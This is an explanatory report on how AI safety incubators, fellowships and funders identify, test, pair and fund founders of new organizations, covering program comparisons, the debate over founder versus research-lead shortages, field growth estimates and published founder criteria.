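# Identifying, selecting and matching founders for new AI safety organizations

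## Who chooses the founders of new AI safety organizations, and at what points?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, especially large-scale harm from very capable systems through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Much of the work happens inside AI companies and universities, but a growing part happens in small independent organizations. Since about 2024, a handful of programs have tried to get more of these organizations started. They advertise for would-be founders, test them, sometimes pair them with a co-founder, and introduce them to potential funders.

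Many new AI safety organizations are research nonprofits funded by grants, such as Redwood Research, a well-known technical laboratory in Berkeley. Others do field-building, which means enlarging or organizing the field through courses, fellowships, recruiting and events. BlueDot Impact, which says it has trained over 10,000 people since 2022, is one of these. A smaller number are companies that sell security or assurance products. Assurance means checking that an AI system behaves as its maker claims. The legal form is a separate choice. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* says a nonprofit suits the work best in most cases, but some founders set up a public-benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose alongside profit.

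### The founder's job, and some terms

Here, a founder is someone who starts an organization and is responsible for its direction, money and people. Funders' terms give a fairly clear picture of what that involves in the first year. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, offers founders "pre-seed" grants that cover 9 to 18 months, during which they develop the idea, build a team and test whether the approach works. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for applicants also list hiring, fundraising, managing and explaining the work to outsiders. The founder also needs a theory of change, an explicit account of how the organization's work would reduce the risk from AI. By the time of the next, larger grant, the project should have a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that holds and administers the money on its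 behalf.

An AI safety nonprofit has no growing revenue to show that it is on the right track, and the outcome it works for, preventing a catastrophe, is almost impossible to measure. Experts also disagree about basic assumptions, so a founder can't simply ask them which problem to work on.

Little on that list is research, so the programs care about founding potential, meaning how likely a person is to start and lead a useful organization, as distinct from doing good research inside one. A research nonprofit needs at least one research lead, a researcher experienced enough to set an agenda and supervise others. The lead may or may not be a founder. If the lead doesn't want to handle work such as payroll and fundraising, a generalist founder, whose strengths are operations, management, fundraising and hiring, can do it.

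An incubator helps individuals or very early teams form an organization, while an accelerator takes teams already formed, for a fixed period, and helps them grow and raise money. The programs use both words loosely. Seldon Labs calls its program an accelerator, but the *Founder Toolkit*, an online directory for AI safety founders, lists it as an incubator. BlueDot's Incubator Week mostly takes pairs who already know each other. A program's name is therefore a less reliable guide than whom it admits and what it does with them.

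### From first contact to first grant

Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit, has the fullest version of the process. It set out to do for AI safety what Charity Entrepreneurship, a charity incubator, does for other causes. Its original plan was to help each person find a complementary co-founder, learn missing skills, and meet mentors and funders. Other programs run shorter versions of this sequence or start partway through it.

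Selection begins before anyone applies, with the search for candidates. Coefficient Giving opened a call for founders, Project Tailwind, in September 2026. According to its *About Project Tailwind*, it is recruiting talent scouts, offering a bounty for successful referrals, increasing its direct outreach and holding pitch days with partner organizations. BlueDot pays $2,000 for each referred person it accepts. When Catalyze Impact (2025) advertised for a "Talent Lead", the duties included headhunting, conferences and identifying promising pools of people. Staff and their acquaintances make the choices at this stage, and these choices are hardly recorded, because rejection figures don't include people nobody thought to approach.

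Program staff nearly always make the decisions at the next stage, the application. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 AI safety organizations, asks founders what they are building, why it matters and how they have tested the idea. It takes references, and its program lead talks once or twice with the strongest applicants. Coefficient Giving's initial screening is coarser. It automatically discards submissions that have no direct bearing on catastrophic AI risk or that its systems flag as AI-written, and it warns that it will not answer everyone. Promising candidates write a proposal and may then get a short pitch meeting, though a few skip straight to the meeting.

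MATS, a Berkeley fellowship that has trained ten cohorts of AI safety researchers and now runs a track for founders and field-builders, leaves much of the decision to its mentors, who are outside experts. Applicants submit a general application, choose "streams", each led by one or more mentors, and complete evaluations specific to the track. After a central review, the mentors' preferences shape any further tests, and applicants have final interviews before any offer. One mentor looks for signs such as having scaled a startup as an early hire, while another looks mainly for intensity and clear communication, so an applicant's chances can depend on which streams they choose.

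Some programs treat the early weeks as a trial and keep testing participants after admission. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program* describes the two phases set out in the organization's 2024 call. In November and December, participants worked online with several possible partners on joint projects and developed proposals for research organizations. Staff aimed for founding teams that combined technical knowledge with entrepreneurial skill. The remaining pairs then spent January together in London, where they prepared to raise money and further tested their partnerships.

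BlueDot shortens the trial to five days and asks applicants to bring their own cofounder. Participants work out what could go wrong with AI, sketch an intervention, test it with experts and, if the pair still wants to pursue the idea together, pitch for funding. They can keep their jobs, so they risk little by taking part, but they also don't have to prove much commitment until the week is over.

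At some point in this sequence, a candidate must also decide to found an organization. Toward the end of Catalyze's online phase, each participant decided whether to continue with the partner they had found, and staff separately judged whether the pair was fit to go on to London. Candidates have more power than the word "selection" suggests, because the strongest have other offers. Seldon Labs listed the chance that key founders would join AI laboratories instead as one of the most likely ways for its second batch to fail.

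Last comes seed funding, the first money large enough to hire on. Programs divide sharply over who controls it:

- BlueDot's staff hear the pitch themselves and can grant up to $200,000 within two weeks.
- Catalyze leaves the decision to a circle of donors, who either choose for themselves or defer to independent regrantors, experts whom the donors trust to allocate money for them. Each round puts three to six proposals before the circle, most of them from Catalyze's own program, and a project can hope for around $50,000 to $300,000, according to Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network*.
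- Constellation funds nobody. It expects most teams to arrive with money and offers the others introductions to funders who make grants of $250,000 and up.
- Seldon invests in the companies it admits, so the admission decision and the funding decision are one and the same.

The last arrangement is quick, but it removes a check. If a founder has to persuade a separate donor or grantmaker, one whom staff have overrated may still fail to raise money. How independent that second opinion is depends on who gives it, and the circle of funders and programs is small. The investors and grantmakers of Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit and venture fund that helps start AI safety organizations, also mentor fellows at MATS. Constellation lets its residents take part in Project Tailwind at the same time. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, handles Seldon's fundraising and runs an incubator of its own.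 Praise from one of these people spreads, and criticism presumably does too.

### The programs in late 2026

The newest entrants date from 2026. Manifund and Mox, a San Francisco workspace, started Surplus, an incubator for software startups meant to serve the public good. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* reports that the organizer had raised $1.5 million, interviewed 20 founders and begun sending out acceptances before applications closed. Manifund's *Surplus, an Incubator for Public Good* gives the terms as $100,000 at a "$2M post-money cap", meaning the money converts into shares at a company value of at most $2 million and so buys at least 5 percent. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* pays people to spend up to two years on one neglected problem, starting with the security of AI systems, and then to pitch an organization that could grow to $10 million or more.

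Seldon's figure of up to $500,000 per startup comes from an AI-generated summary on the Effective Altruism movement's *Opportunities Board*, so it deserves some caution. Halcyon says on Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that it makes grants, advises accomplished leaders on career moves and incubates new nonprofits and companies. It takes people on one at a time rather than in cohorts.

| Program | Individuals or formed teams | Length | Money offered | Matches co-founders? | Latest round |
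|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Individuals and teams | About 3 months, in two phases | Stipend on request; possible $50k–300k from donors | Yes, through joint projects | Pilot in winter 2024/25; several programs a year planned from 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact, Incubator Week | Pairs; rare solo exceptions | 5 days | Up to $200k in grants | Not in the week itself; separate database | Still listed; next date to be announced |
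| MATS, Founding & Field-Building track | Individuals | 10 weeks, with a possible 6–12 month extension | No set seed sum | Not advertised; pairs fellows with mentors | 28 September–4 December 2026 |
| Seldon Labs | Teams preferred; solo founders possible | 3 months | Investment of up to $500k | Not advertised | Second batch, planned for January–April 2026 |
| Constellation, Founders Residency | 3–6 founding teams; solo founders welcome | 6 months | None, and no equity taken | No | 11 January–2 July 2027; applications closed |
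| Halcyon Futures | Individual leaders | No fixed length | Grants and investments, no set sum | Not advertised | Continuous |
| Manifund, Surplus | About 10 founders | 12 weeks | $100k investment | Not advertised | 27 July–16 October 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, Navigators Incubator | Individuals or teams of up to three | 6 months to 2 years | Current salary matched up to a cap, plus research costs | No; participants build their own team | First cohort, open to applications |

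MATS gives the length of its track as 12 weeks in one place and 10 in another, but the published dates span 10 weeks. Catalyze is the only program in the table that makes matching central to its work, and its 2026 activity is the hardest to confirm. In September 2025 it was still hiring people to run the larger schedule.

Constellation, by contrast, now selects founders at a later stage. Its earlier Incubator ran for four months with rolling admission, took "pre-idea entrepreneurs" and offered them a place to meet possible co-founders. The Founders Residency that replaced it is for people who have settled on what to build and have tested the plan, often in other programs. Those still exploring are referred to a research fellowship. So at the end of 2026, a motivated person with no idea or co-founder had fewer obvious programs to apply to than the length of the table suggests. The options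 include Navigators, for those with a security background, and the MATS track.

Some related programs stop short of founding organizations. The Generator Residency, which Constellation runs with Kairos, another field-building group, brought 27 generalists to Berkeley for three months in the summer of 2026. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes workshops, a talent directory and chief-of-staff jobs more than new institutions. The Future of Life Foundation, which incubates organizations, paid individuals $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of pilot projects in 2025, according to its *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*.

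### Founders whom no program chose

Many of the field's best-known organizations predate Catalyze's 2024 pilot. Redwood Research dates from 2021 and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development, from 2022. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, started as a team inside another nonprofit and became independent in 2023.

The direct route has since become faster and much better funded. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, up from $351 million the year before, and it regards helping to create missing organizations as part of its job. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives two examples. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. It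 also approved an initial $10 million for the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. That approval came 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant there now needs the active approval of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

Neither man went through a cohort or a trial week with a prospective partner. The funder relied on the reputation each had built over years in research and on what its staff could learn in the conversations. A research reputation is only indirect evidence that someone can run an organization. In principle, Project Tailwind offers anyone the same kind of access, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Applicants without a research reputation first have to earn a pitch meeting, and many will try to get the references, partners and early results they need through the programs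 in the table.

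## Is the field short of founders, or of experienced research leads?

An incubator makes most sense if good projects are waiting for someone to start them. But a new research organization also needs a research lead. If experienced researchers are scarcer than founders, an incubator may mostly pull them from teams that already depend on them. People who train, fund and hire for the field have argued that both founders and research leads are in short supply. The evidence for each claim is thin, and much of it comes from one organization, MATS.

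### What employers told MATS

In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to pick the organizations they came from, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Few of the interviewees worked on governance. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study", and he usually doesn't say how many people held a given view.

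He found that technical organizations attract plenty of promising juniors but have too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. A grant can pay for more juniors, but it doesn't give the seniors more time, and a team that grows too fast can overwhelm them. Managers therefore look for people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. They also try hard to avoid bad hires, so they give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has, than to credentials, interviews or publications.

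Money might still help if it brought in senior people from other fields, but that seems to be slow. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. They came from areas such as technology, law and policy, so senior AI researchers may find the move different. Not all employers lack supervisors, either. Some large organizations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

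MATS sorts the people these employers want into three types. Connectors create new research agendas, Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, and Amplifiers manage projects and people or turn technical work into action. In a typical small research organization, the founder is the only Connector, and the Iterators carry out the founder's ideas. Amplifiers are the closest match to generalist founders.

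The types come from an earlier round of 31 interviews that MATS held in the winter and spring of 2024. At the time, most employers wanted Iterators. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff were keener on Amplifiers, who could take over some of the management, and hardly any employers were looking for a Connector. MATS ran the interviews partly to check a common claim that the field lacked research leadership. It found the claim partly true, mainly for mid-sized organizations, but even there people skills often mattered more than research vision.

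By late 2025, technical employers still preferred Iterators, but a majority of those interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the second round of interviews covered more kinds of organization. Teichman also told a reader that MATS had not expressly assessed how well the 2024 findings had held up. His impression was that the three types still fit but the emphasis was shifting.

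Neither round of interviews provides much evidence about founders. The interviewees mostly spoke for existing organizations, which have no reason to advertise for someone to start another one. One reader of the 2024 study compared its approach to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

### The case for a founder shortage

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) makes the fullest case that the field is short of founders. Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argues that a founder or field-builder adds more than an extra researcher does, by recruiting, training and placing other people. He thinks the field discourages people from these roles by giving researchers more status, often better pay, and easier access to offices and advisers. He adds that funders have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organizations.

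Kidd warns that his post contains "a lot of hot takes" and that he has a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder. MATS has since made a similar claim in the advertisement for its founding track, writing that promising ideas outnumber the "general managers" who could lead them and that money is growing faster than the field's capacity to use it. The advertisement gives no count of ideas or managers.

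Some funders agree, at least about capacity-building organizations, which bring people into the field or train them. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that she believes many of the latest hires at larger organizations, including Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help shape such an organization. She thinks they would do more good that way, though she admits she has no rigorous method for comparing the two. When she put the idea to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, he said he didn't know how many of them were capable of it, but he thought those who were should strongly consider it.

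The argument predates the incubators. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn argued that existing organizations were not growing fast enough to absorb the unused talent. He had just founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, and said this biased him.

A critic who replied to Kidd disagreed, arguing that large organizations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can take in a great many people, so anyone who merely wants a bigger field should join one of them. The critic also argued that new organizations need founders with their own strategic view, because charities have no market to correct them. In the critic's view, urging young people to start something would by default produce companies that sell training environments to AI developers. Kidd answered that he knew of two such companies, against roughly 150 organizations that promote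 AI safety. Those figures cover only what safety-minded people had already founded, so they are weak evidence about whom a recruitment drive would attract.

Weronika Zurek reviewed published sources on hiring and talent in late April 2026 for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) and found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. The claims she found rested on anecdote or on reasoning from vague information, and she knew of no incubator that had published anything about a scarcity of promising founders. She estimates that people start at most a few tens of AI safety organizations a year, and that perhaps only a few of these matter much. She suspects the field could use more founders, but thinks it might equally have enough of them and too little infrastructure to support them.

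That doesn't rule out a shortage. Zurek points out that if an organization can't find a new leader, one of its researchers may step in out of duty, so outsiders no longer see the problem. A shortage of founders would be even harder to see, because an organization that nobody starts has no vacancy to count. Incubators could supply better evidence by publishing how many applicants met their standard and how many places they left unfilled.

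Zurek had been around AI safety for only four months when she wrote the review, and she warns that outside its section on grantmaking it draws heavily on Kidd and MATS. So the interviews, the post, the advertisement and much of the review share a source. The shortage of senior supervisors is better supported than the shortage of founders, because that claim comes from employers describing their own hiring. The founder shortage is so far a plausible opinion held by people who fund founders, train them or are founders themselves.

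### What the growth figures can show

Kidd also writes that deployed research talent, meaning roughly the researchers actually at work, is growing 1.25x a year, and he wants the field to grow between 10x and 100x in eight years. At the current rate, it would grow about 6x in eight years and take a little over ten years to grow 10x. Reaching 10x in eight years would take growth of about 1.33x a year, and reaching 100x would take about 1.78x.

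*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) finds a similar rate by fitting curves to organizations' founding dates and estimated staff numbers. On those curves, the number of people at technical safety organizations grew 21 percent a year and the number of organizations 24 percent. The analysis estimates a 2025 total of about 1,100 people, 600 of them technical. Its author found the organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff from their websites. Readers objected that this misses people who do safety work in university departments and other places not labeled as AI safety. Kidd had also shared some of the data, so it isn't a fully independent check on his figure.

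The same author estimated 400 people for 2022. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40 percent a year, which would be fast enough for Kidd's lower target. Some of the rise probably comes from better counting, though, because organizations that already existed in 2021 employ about half of the non-technical staff on the 2025 list.

| Growth per year | Basis | Size after eight years |
|---|---|---|
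| 1.21x | Fitted curve for technical staff | 4.6x |
| 1.25x | Kidd's figure for deployed talent | 6x |
| 1.33x | Needed for Kidd's lower target | 10x |
| 1.40x | Estimates of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 | 15x |
| 1.78x | Needed for Kidd's upper target | 100x |

The upper target looks very ambitious from here. Starting from 1,100 people, it would mean a field of 110,000.

Whatever the exact growth rate, many more people want to enter the field than it absorbs. Zurek cites an expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates of research fellowships in 2026, while 25 percent growth on a base of 1,100 would add about 275 people. Even if the count of 1,100 missed half the field, there would be places for only about one fellow in four. Some fellows will return to their studies or take another fellowship, so competition for those places is less severe than this ratio implies.

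None of this shows whether founders or supervisors are holding back growth, since either could create more places. The count does contain some evidence against a founder shortage. If founders were the scarcer group, we would expect the number of organizations to grow more slowly than the number of staff, but on the fitted curves it grew slightly faster. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and the list includes university groups and one-person projects.

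Kidd's figures also complicate the idea that the field is short of supervisors. Applications to mentor at MATS are growing much faster than deployed talent, by 1.5x a year in one copy of his post and 2.2x in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI safety undervalues founders*. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in the summer of 2022 but only 27 percent for the winter of 2026. Evidently quite a few researchers are willing to supervise, at least for ten weeks. We can't tell from the acceptance rate whether MATS rejected most of the 2026 applicants because they weren't good enough or because it lacked room.

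### When a research lead leaves to found

The two shortages are hard to separate because founders and research leads often come from the same pool. According to Zurek, incubators and funders want some proof of credibility, and the usual way to get it is a research career. This filters out most people whose strengths lie elsewhere, so the field ends up turning its researchers into leaders.

An invented example shows how that can reduce supervision. Suppose a laboratory has three research leads, each able to supervise four juniors well, or 12 in total. One lead leaves to found a new organization. In her first year, fundraising, hiring and legal work take up half her time, and she can supervise only two juniors there. The table gives the number of juniors with good supervision across both organizations.

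| | The laboratory can't replace her | A senior colleague takes over her team |
|---|---|---|
| She founds alone | 10 | 14 |
| A generalist co-founder takes over the fundraising and administration | 12 | 16 |

If nobody can replace her, the field at best moves supervision from one place to another, and it may lose some in the first year. The field gains only if someone at the laboratory was ready to lead but had no team. A generalist co-founder helps in either case by freeing up research time for the lead, but in this example finding a replacement helps twice as much. However, the colleague who steps up has less time for her own experiments. The employers who spoke to MATS thought few people were ready to step up.

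The result changes if the laboratory wasn't using its leads fully. If an internal limit had kept each lead to two juniors, the two who stay could take on the departing lead's pair without strain, and every junior she supervises at the new organization would be a gain. The field therefore loses least when founders come from large organizations with spare supervisors and a hiring limit.

Many researchers start organizations mainly to pursue an agenda that their employer won't, and counting the junior researchers who lose supervision leaves out this reason. A new agenda may justify a year of lost supervision, but it may also turn out to have no value.

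Some founders don't leave a team to start their organization. Bergal describes how Hobbhahn paused his PhD in early 2023 to join MATS, where he developed his agenda and met some of his first colleagues, and then started Apollo. Hobbhahn says Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. Bergal's own proposal also limits the loss of supervisors, because the newest members of a large team are less likely to be supervising anyone. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, suggested to her that researchers spend more of their time on capacity-building while staying in research, which avoids the loss altogether.

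However, a capacity-building organization can make the supervisor shortage worse. It may not need a research lead of its own, but if it mainly brings in beginners, it increases the number of people who need one. Zurek notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so experienced managers from other fields might take on some of the supervision, though they are also hard to find.

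### How AI agents change who is needed

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing code on their own, now do much of the routine work that juniors used to do. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. According to the interviewees, senior engineers get far more out of the tools than juniors do, because they notice and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and leave others to rewrite it later. Over the next two to five years, organizations expect to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who can choose good research questions, direct agents, judge what they produce, and deal with other people.

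This is why employers expect to want Connectors more than they do now. Teichman says that AI companies still hire Iterators but admit that AI will largely replace those skills within a few years. They are starting to look for people who are both Connectors and Iterators, or at least for Iterators with exceptional judgment about what to try. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reaches a similar conclusion about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The hard part is turning a vague worry into a precise, answerable question and deciding which questions matter. Africa thought in March 2026 that AI was unlikely to replace human judgment on this within 18 months, and argued that the field should stop paying for implementation capacity. That forecast runs only to about September 2027, which is a short time compared with the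 life of a new organization.

A research lead with a good agenda and a few AI agents may be able to do what once took a team, so she has fewer people to hire and manage. Small organizations built around one person's ideas would then be easier to start, and a generalist co-founder would have less to do. But if she has to check the agents' work as closely as a junior researcher's, her time still limits how much she can do. MATS's interviewees also reported growing demand for Amplifiers, especially in governance, where the work depends on relationships and on explaining technical matters to officials. Agents that run experiments don't reduce that need much.

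People disagree about how far training programs should adjust. A reader of Bergal's essay guessed that about half of the people who take up AI safety in the following year would always lag behind AI systems in research ability, and concluded that programs should spend less on beginners. That guess depends on the reader's expectation of extremely capable AI by about 2028. Another reader replied that most of people's positive impact in the field doesn't come from their research, and that newcomers can use the same AI systems to catch up.

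Junior posts are also where people learn to judge experiments, by doing many of them under someone who already knows how. If organizations stop hiring for these posts, the present shortage of research leads is likely to last, because fewer people will get the training to become leads.

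## What makes a good founder, as opposed to a good researcher?

Several programs that recruit founders have published lists of what they look for. Staff write these lists to attract applicants and may choose founders on other grounds, but the lists still show where the programs disagree, for example on whether a founder needs to know much about AI safety before starting.

### The written criteria

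In 2023, Catalyze planned to judge researchers and generalists by different standards. Researchers would need a good academic or engineering record, a strong understanding of AI safety, an aptitude for managing research and a promising proposal for an organization. A panel of outside experts would help judge the proposals, and staff would also consider whether each had a clear path to impact and could grow. Generalists would need about two years of project management experience and strong problem-solving skills, and ideally would have already built a successful company. Both groups would have to be ambitiously altruistic, "value-aligned" and easy to work with.

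Most of the researchers' list would work equally well for filling a senior research post. Only the aptitude for managing research has much to do with founding. Catalyze also expected suitable researchers to be harder to find than suitable entrepreneurs. Before its first program, it rated the chance of attracting fewer than seven suitable researchers with promising proposals as "medium", and the chance of attracting fewer than seven suitable entrepreneurs as "low". This was a guess, but it fits what employers later told MATS about the scarcity of people who can set an agenda.

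Catalyze Impact had changed its standards by the time it opened applications in 2024. Researchers no longer needed their own proposal if they were willing to work on someone else's. Generalists now needed a reasonable understanding of AI safety, about as much as an introductory BlueDot course gives. Catalyze also added an "all-rounder" profile for people with some of both skill sets. It wanted everyone to have commitment, initiative, "a lot of grit" and a scout mindset, which it described as being open to other views and changing course when new information calls for it. It no longer listed ease of working together, although the 2023 plan had named poor fit between co-founders as one of the more likely reasons its organizations would fail.

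BlueDot Impact has published less. After its first incubator, staff planned to choose people for later ones by the quality of their written problem statements, and then to interview them. *A BlueDot incubator v1* describes the aim as finding people who are "both capable and mission-aligned". For the second round, *Announcing Incubator Week v2* described the people BlueDot wanted as "buildery". BlueDot's courses on AI strategy and technical safety fed that round and had drawn over 2,000 applications, so staff could assume some knowledge of the field. BlueDot now aims Incubator Week at people who already work in AI safety, biosecurity or a related field.

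*Founding and Field-Building* describes the fellows MATS wants for its founding track as "driven, resourceful, and principled". MATS considers earlier AI safety experience helpful but not required. Mentors set the more specific criteria, and they want quite different people. The table compares some of their criteria with Catalyze's.

| Criteria | Motivation | Record or skills | Knowledge of AI safety | Own idea needed? |
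|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze 2023, researchers | Altruistic, shares the program's values | Good academic or engineering record; aptitude for managing research | Strong | Yes |
| Catalyze 2023, generalists | Same | About two years of project management; ideally a successful company | None listed | No |
| Catalyze 2024 | Wants to prevent severe harm from AI | Technical, operational or a mix | At least reasonable | No, if willing to join someone else's |
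| MATS, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot | "Burning desire" to make AI go well | Hard work and clear communication; any background | None listed | No; mentor and fellow design the project |
| MATS, talent and field-building stream | Strong wish to reduce the risk of losing control of AI | Fast progress at a startup, consultancy or technology company, or a record of running AI safety programs | Not needed with a strong outside record | Not listed |
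| MATS, assurance companies stream | Not listed | Successful machine-learning research, or experience in security or as a founding engineer | None listed | No; mentors offer a shortlist |

Almost every description of a good founder includes concern about AI risk and some form of initiative. Halcyon's mentors, for instance, told MATS that they wanted "self starters" who "default to action". They expect fellows to arrive with rough ideas and opinions, but not a polished pitch.

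The programs disagree about the importance of knowing the field and about whose idea the organization should pursue. According to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, Erwan has would-be company founders start with no fixed idea, map out threats, choose one, and compare possible responses by how promising they are and how well they suit the founder's skills. Catalyze's first plan, by contrast, would have required researchers to have a promising proposal to be admitted. Two of Catalyze's later criteria, grit and a scout mindset, also conflict, because grit means continuing when others doubt the plan and a scout mindset means taking those doubts seriously. Presumably a good founder knows when to do each, but that is hard to describe in an advertisement for founders.

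The programs rarely define their most important terms, with the exception of "scout mindset". Two interviewers could easily understand "value-aligned", "principled", "mission-aligned", "capable" or "grit" differently. The clear criteria are the ones an applicant can put on a CV, such as two years of project management, five years at a top consultancy or a finished course. Catalyze's 2024 description of a generalist, which mentions finance, law, human resources and contracts, comes closest to the work that fills a founder's first year. The programs chose these criteria by judgment, and whether such traits predict success is an empirical question.

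### How much research does a founder need to know?

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd complains that the field rewards researchers over builders. He thinks the people most worried about AI catastrophe tend to be skeptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory, and that such people rarely enjoy courting investors or releasing an unfinished product. He offers no data for this claim about personality. If he is right, programs that select hard for concern about AI will unintentionally lose many natural founders, and the criteria above show that most programs do select for concern.

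Kidd also lists eight successful founders who work mainly in research roles, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, Beth Barnes of METR and Hobbhahn of Apollo. He sees this as evidence of a status ladder that rewards technical prestige. A Redwood executive replied with a simpler explanation. An AI safety organization's product is often research, and talented researchers are one of its main inputs, so its head should spend a lot of time thinking about research. The executive compared this to Elon Musk knowing about rockets. Kidd agreed that researchers should generally lead research organizations, but still argued that the field undervalues founders who do other work, such as recruiting, advocacy or building products.

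The two sides are closer than the title of his post suggests, but they disagree about organizations that don't produce research and about what any founder has to understand.

Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, gave the fullest argument that founders need deep understanding. He thinks that because a charity has no market to correct it, its founder has to do so, using her own view of which problems matter and why. He wants founders to show that they have such a view by writing in public, or to spend a substantial period under a mentor who has done so. He thinks the Centre for Effective Altruism, which nobody with research experience had led for many years, went badly because it lacked this understanding.

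Kidd didn't accept that the Centre needed researchers in charge, though he admitted he knew less about it. He agreed that founders should work through their ideas with other people, but didn't think they had to publish research or write on forums to do so.

A funder can read a prospective founder's writing before giving any money, and can see how the founder responded when somebody found a mistake. But judging founders by their writing favors those who write well and have time to do it, and the people who decide what counts as good strategy belong to the same small circle that already makes the grants. One reader of the thread asked how anyone identifies good strategic judgment, since the standard seemed fuzzy. Habryka said the best organizations he knew of had founders who wrote a lot, but that even this wasn't a great predictor and he didn't know what was.

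Another commenter wanted founders who notice problems that everyone else has missed. On this view, people should start organizations to handle problems nobody is handling, and asking around won't reveal these because others don't see them. The commenter worried that incubators, pitch circulation and calls for proposals lead founders to whatever is already fashionable, such as a fifth company that evaluates AI models. Kidd replied that there were only three or four decent-sized evaluators for a very large job, and that many founders and funders have long lists of things they want someone to build. If he is right, a program can supply the idea and look for someone to carry it out. But the commenter's view implies that the idea is much of what makes a founder worth choosing, so a program that offers a shortlist of projects loses its best evidence about who to choose.

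### Does every successful organization have an experienced co-founder?

The most testable claim in the thread came from Neel, a researcher and MATS mentor, who generally advises people to found only after some time in the field. Founders constantly have to make hard judgments without a mentor to defer to, and they often get no clear signal when they are wrong. He thinks field-building is a little more forgiving, but even there a founder needs strong connections and a sense of what will work. He was happy for people without this experience to join a co-founder who had it, but he struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder.

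Someone asked Neel about Apollo Research. One person replied that Chris Akin, Apollo's chief operating officer, was highly experienced. Another pointed out that Neel had meant experience in AI safety, and that Akin's LinkedIn profile listed none. Akin also joined shortly after Apollo started, so he may not count as a co-founder. Hobbhahn had paused a PhD to join MATS a few months before he started Apollo. Apollo therefore looks like an exception to Neel's rule, unless a few years of doctoral study and some months of safety research count as "highly experienced".

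One exception doesn't refute a rule of thumb, and Neel had only said he struggled to think of one. But more examples wouldn't settle whether the rule is right, because funders tend to back people with a research reputation. If inexperienced teams seldom get money, few of them will succeed, and experience will look necessary even if it isn't.

Kidd argued that people learn founding mostly by doing it, and cited Neel as an example. When Kidd first approached him about mentoring at MATS, Neel had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd knew, no significant mentoring or field-building experience. Kidd now rates him among the field's most effective mentors. This is a fair point about how quickly people can grow, but it is weaker evidence about founders, because a bad mentor harms a few fellows for a season and the program can step in.

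When pressed further, Kidd said that strong researchers should found research organizations, and that founders of other kinds of organizations might learn on the job. A commenter objected that people who don't understand the field shouldn't be building it, and that even an advocate has to know what to advocate and why. Kidd conceded that the best field-building organizations he could think of had founders with field-building experience, though he suspected "the bar might be surprisingly low". The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a founder has to know at the start, and whether a co-founder can supply that knowledge instead.

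Another commenter, who works in field-building, took a middle position. They thought that building and research skills were fairly unrelated in practice, and that the field was doing too little to pair builders with researchers. But they acknowledged that people with a strong understanding of research had built the most influential organizations so far.

Research programs don't necessarily produce the judgment that these critics want. In the same thread, Kidd agreed with Habryka that a growing number of MATS mentors care mainly about whether fellows can carry out research, and less about whether they understand AI safety strategy. He also thought the share of fellows who looked like strong Connectors had probably fallen, though their number had risen as the program grew. Habryka sees this as a decline in quality, while Kidd sees it as a sign that MATS is giving employers what they ask for.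 One person who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had slipped slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in the fourth. Either way, finishing a research fellowship is weaker evidence than it once was that someone has their own view of what the field needs.

### Appetite for risk

Kidd thinks concern about AI drives away people who tolerate risk, so he wants the field to make an effort to attract them. A commenter named Cleo replied that AI safety founders should be averse to risk because their potential losses differ from an investor's. An investor can lose no more than the stake but can gain many times that amount, so it makes sense to back many bold, unrelated companies and let a few winners cover the losses. A project meant to prevent catastrophe can also make one more likely, and nothing limits that loss.

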